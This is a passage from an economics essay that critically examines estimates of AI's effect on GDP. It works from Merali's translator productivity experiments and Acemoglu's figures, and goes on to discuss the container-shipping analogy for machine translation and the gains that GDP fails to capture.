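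Acemoglu used a productivity gain of 27%, the average of 14% from a call centre and 40% from an experiment on office writing. Both studies used models that were out of date by 2024. In the translator experiment, models with training compute similar to those in the two studies gave 54.9% and 72.8% of the gain from the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Merali assumes that the same proportions hold in other work, so he raises the call-centre figure from 14% to 25.5% (14 ÷ 0.549) and the writing figure from 40% to 54.9% (40 ÷ 0.728). Extending the trend to the models he expected by 2030 brings the average to 61.2%.

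Better models explain less than half of the difference between Merali's estimate and Acemoglu's, however. Acemoglu assumed that only 23% of the tasks AI could do would be profitable to automate within ten years, which lowers his estimate to 0.7%. Merali assumes 100%, which by itself makes the result 4.3 times as large, while the better models make it 2.3 times as large. With Acemoglu's 23%, Merali's estimate would be 1.6%.

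Merali has a good reason to reject the 23% figure. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to buy cameras. LLMs are far cheaper to run, and all the AI use in his experiment cost less than a dollar. But 100% looks too high. A hospital that wants an LLM to draft discharge letters has to connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Large companies in the WTO's business survey named implementation costs and integration difficulties among the main obstacles to using AI.

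### Are translators like other workers?

LLMs are unusually well suited to translation because a translator usually has everything she needs on the page, and what she produces is also text. But a manager may spend her morning persuading two departments to share a budget, and a better model won't necessarily make them agree sooner.

Merali says his estimate is too low because translators are among the occupations most exposed to AI. But if better models help translators more than other workers, applying the translators' trend to everyone makes the estimate too high. A better argument for his conclusion would be that small models already translate fairly well, so other tasks have more room to improve.

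Merali's follow-up experiment suggests that translators gain more from better models than some other professionals do. It tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks such as writing a crisis memo or evaluating a supplier's contract. A tenfold rise in training compute reduced the time they took by 5.9%, compared with 12.3% for translators. The registration, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, described a plan for 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, but the results cover only three.

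Better models also didn't improve the quality of the finished work. The best models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people who used AI scored about 4.3 regardless of the model. Some users evidently made good drafts worse. Companies might get better results by leaving such tasks to the AI, but an estimate based on how much AI helps workers doesn't include that possibility.

### How the follow-up leads to 20%

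The follow-up nevertheless forecasts a larger gain than the translator study, about 20% over a decade. Each year of progress in AI models, from all causes rather than compute alone, cut time per task by about 8%. Merali assumes that productivity on exposed tasks will keep growing by 8% a year. Starting from Acemoglu's 27% gain, ten years of such growth would make workers 1.27 × 1.08¹⁰, or 2.74, times as productive on those tasks as without AI. Multiplying that 174% gain by 11.3% gives about 20%.

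This treats a gain in speed as a saving in cost. Someone who works 2.74 times as fast needs 64% less time. The exposed work makes up 11.3% of the economy's costs, so the saving is only 64% of that, or 7.2%. Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, the saving would be just 11.3%. The economy can gain more only if it shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper, for example because clients order many more market analyses.

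The next table shows how much this shift matters. The elasticity is the percentage by which the economy's use of a task rises, relative to other tasks, when the task's relative cost falls by 1%.

| Elasticity between tasks | 61.2% faster (translator study) | 174% faster (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 19.8% |

Merali's two estimates match the bottom row. An elasticity of 2 seems high for much office work, because tasks often depend on each other. A company that can get a market analysis for a tenth of the old price still needs a manager to read it and decide what to do.

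His method also leaves out some possible gains. It assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work and doesn't speed up scientific discovery. If AI makes researchers much more productive, the total could be well above 20%, and the translator experiment would be little help in estimating it.

Other forecasts also vary widely. The 6.9% is equivalent to about 0.67% a year, almost the same as the median estimate of 0.68 percentage points by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which the WTO used in its model. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. The 20% is equivalent to about 1.8% a year, more than the 1.5% that the bank Goldman Sachs projected for the United States.

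### Why the three methods disagree

All three methods multiply a share of the economy by a saving or productivity gain, but they use very different shares.

| Method | Share of the economy | Saving or gain on that share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on translation | 0.16% of GDP | 50% | 0.08% |
| Extra trade, applying the eBay figure to all US imports | 8% of spending | About 2% | About 0.2% |
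| Extrapolation from translators | 11.3% of costs | 61.2% | 6.9% |

The first row covers a large fall in the price of translation, which few people buy. The second covers a slight fall in the cost of a lot of trade. The third covers accounting, programming, customer service and any other work an LLM could help with. Translators supply evidence about how fast AI improves, but their work makes up a tiny part of the 6.9%, so citing that figure as the value of machine translation would be a mistake.

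### Is machine translation like container shipping?

Weber and Mehandru expect a much larger change than the first two rows show. In *The 2020s political economy of machine translation* (2021), they propose that machine translation will do for ideas in the 2020s what container shipping did for goods in the second half of the twentieth century. Dockers used to load and unload ships crate by crate, but a container can move from lorry to ship to train without anyone opening it.

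AI translation resembles container shipping in some ways. Both remove a slow, expensive step from cross-border trade, and both take work from the people who used to do it. Translation software can spread faster, because it doesn't need new ships, cranes and ports.

The analogy with container shipping works best for things that consist entirely of words, such as research papers, manuals and lectures. Containers carry most kinds of manufactured goods, and language is only a minor obstacle to buying many of them. A container also usually carries something that a buyer has already ordered, while a translated research paper may reach a reader who has never heard of its authors, doesn't trust their results and lacks the equipment to use them.

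Weber and Mehandru also warn that such technologies don't reduce all costs equally. Shipping containers favoured ports that could handle large ships, and machine translation may favour ideas written in the languages that software handles best. They argue that how companies license and deploy the software will affect who benefits.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces. A free translation has no price, so GDP leaves out its value to the user. If a woman used to pay $100 to have her grandmother's letters translated and now uses a free app, she has both the translation and $100 to spend on something else. Unless statisticians record that the price of translation has fallen, real GDP shows no gain.

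The gains from AI translation that national accounts miss are mainly those people get as readers, travellers and migrants. Companies' savings are easier to see. If a manufacturer spends less on translating manuals, its profits rise or its prices fall, and either can raise measured GDP.

That gain may be small compared with the whole economy. The $12 billion a year assumed earlier for Google's translations is about 0.01% of world GDP. Even if the true value were ten times as high, it would be only about 0.1%. An average is also a poor measure of the few translations that matter a great deal, such as one that helps a patient explain her symptoms.

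New products cause a different problem, because statisticians measure inflation by comparing prices of the same product over time, and a Chinese novel translated for the first time has no earlier English price. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare describe how economists value new products such as the minivan. Economists estimate the price at which nobody would buy the product, then add up how much more than the actual price each buyer would have paid.

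Suppose a reader would pay up to $15 for a translated novel and gets it for $5. If she would otherwise have spent the $5 on another book worth exactly $5 to her, she gains $10 but GDP stays the same. Machine translation makes many such products available at once, including foreign videos, games and goods from small sellers. How much buyers gain depends on how different these products are from what was already on sale.

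Ideas can eventually raise GDP, but the national accounts don't record where those ideas came from. If an engineer reads a Japanese patent and designs a better battery five years later, the extra output counts as her company's productivity growth.

The potential gain from spreading ideas is much larger than the gain from cheaper translation. Li (2011) modelled trade and the spread of technology among 31 countries, and estimated that removing all barriers to that spread would raise welfare by 4% to 60%, depending on the country. Most of those barriers would remain even with perfect translation, since companies also need patent licences, skilled workers and machinery. But language accounted for almost half of the extra time that Japanese inventions took to reach American inventors, so it may be a large share of the barriers in some fields.
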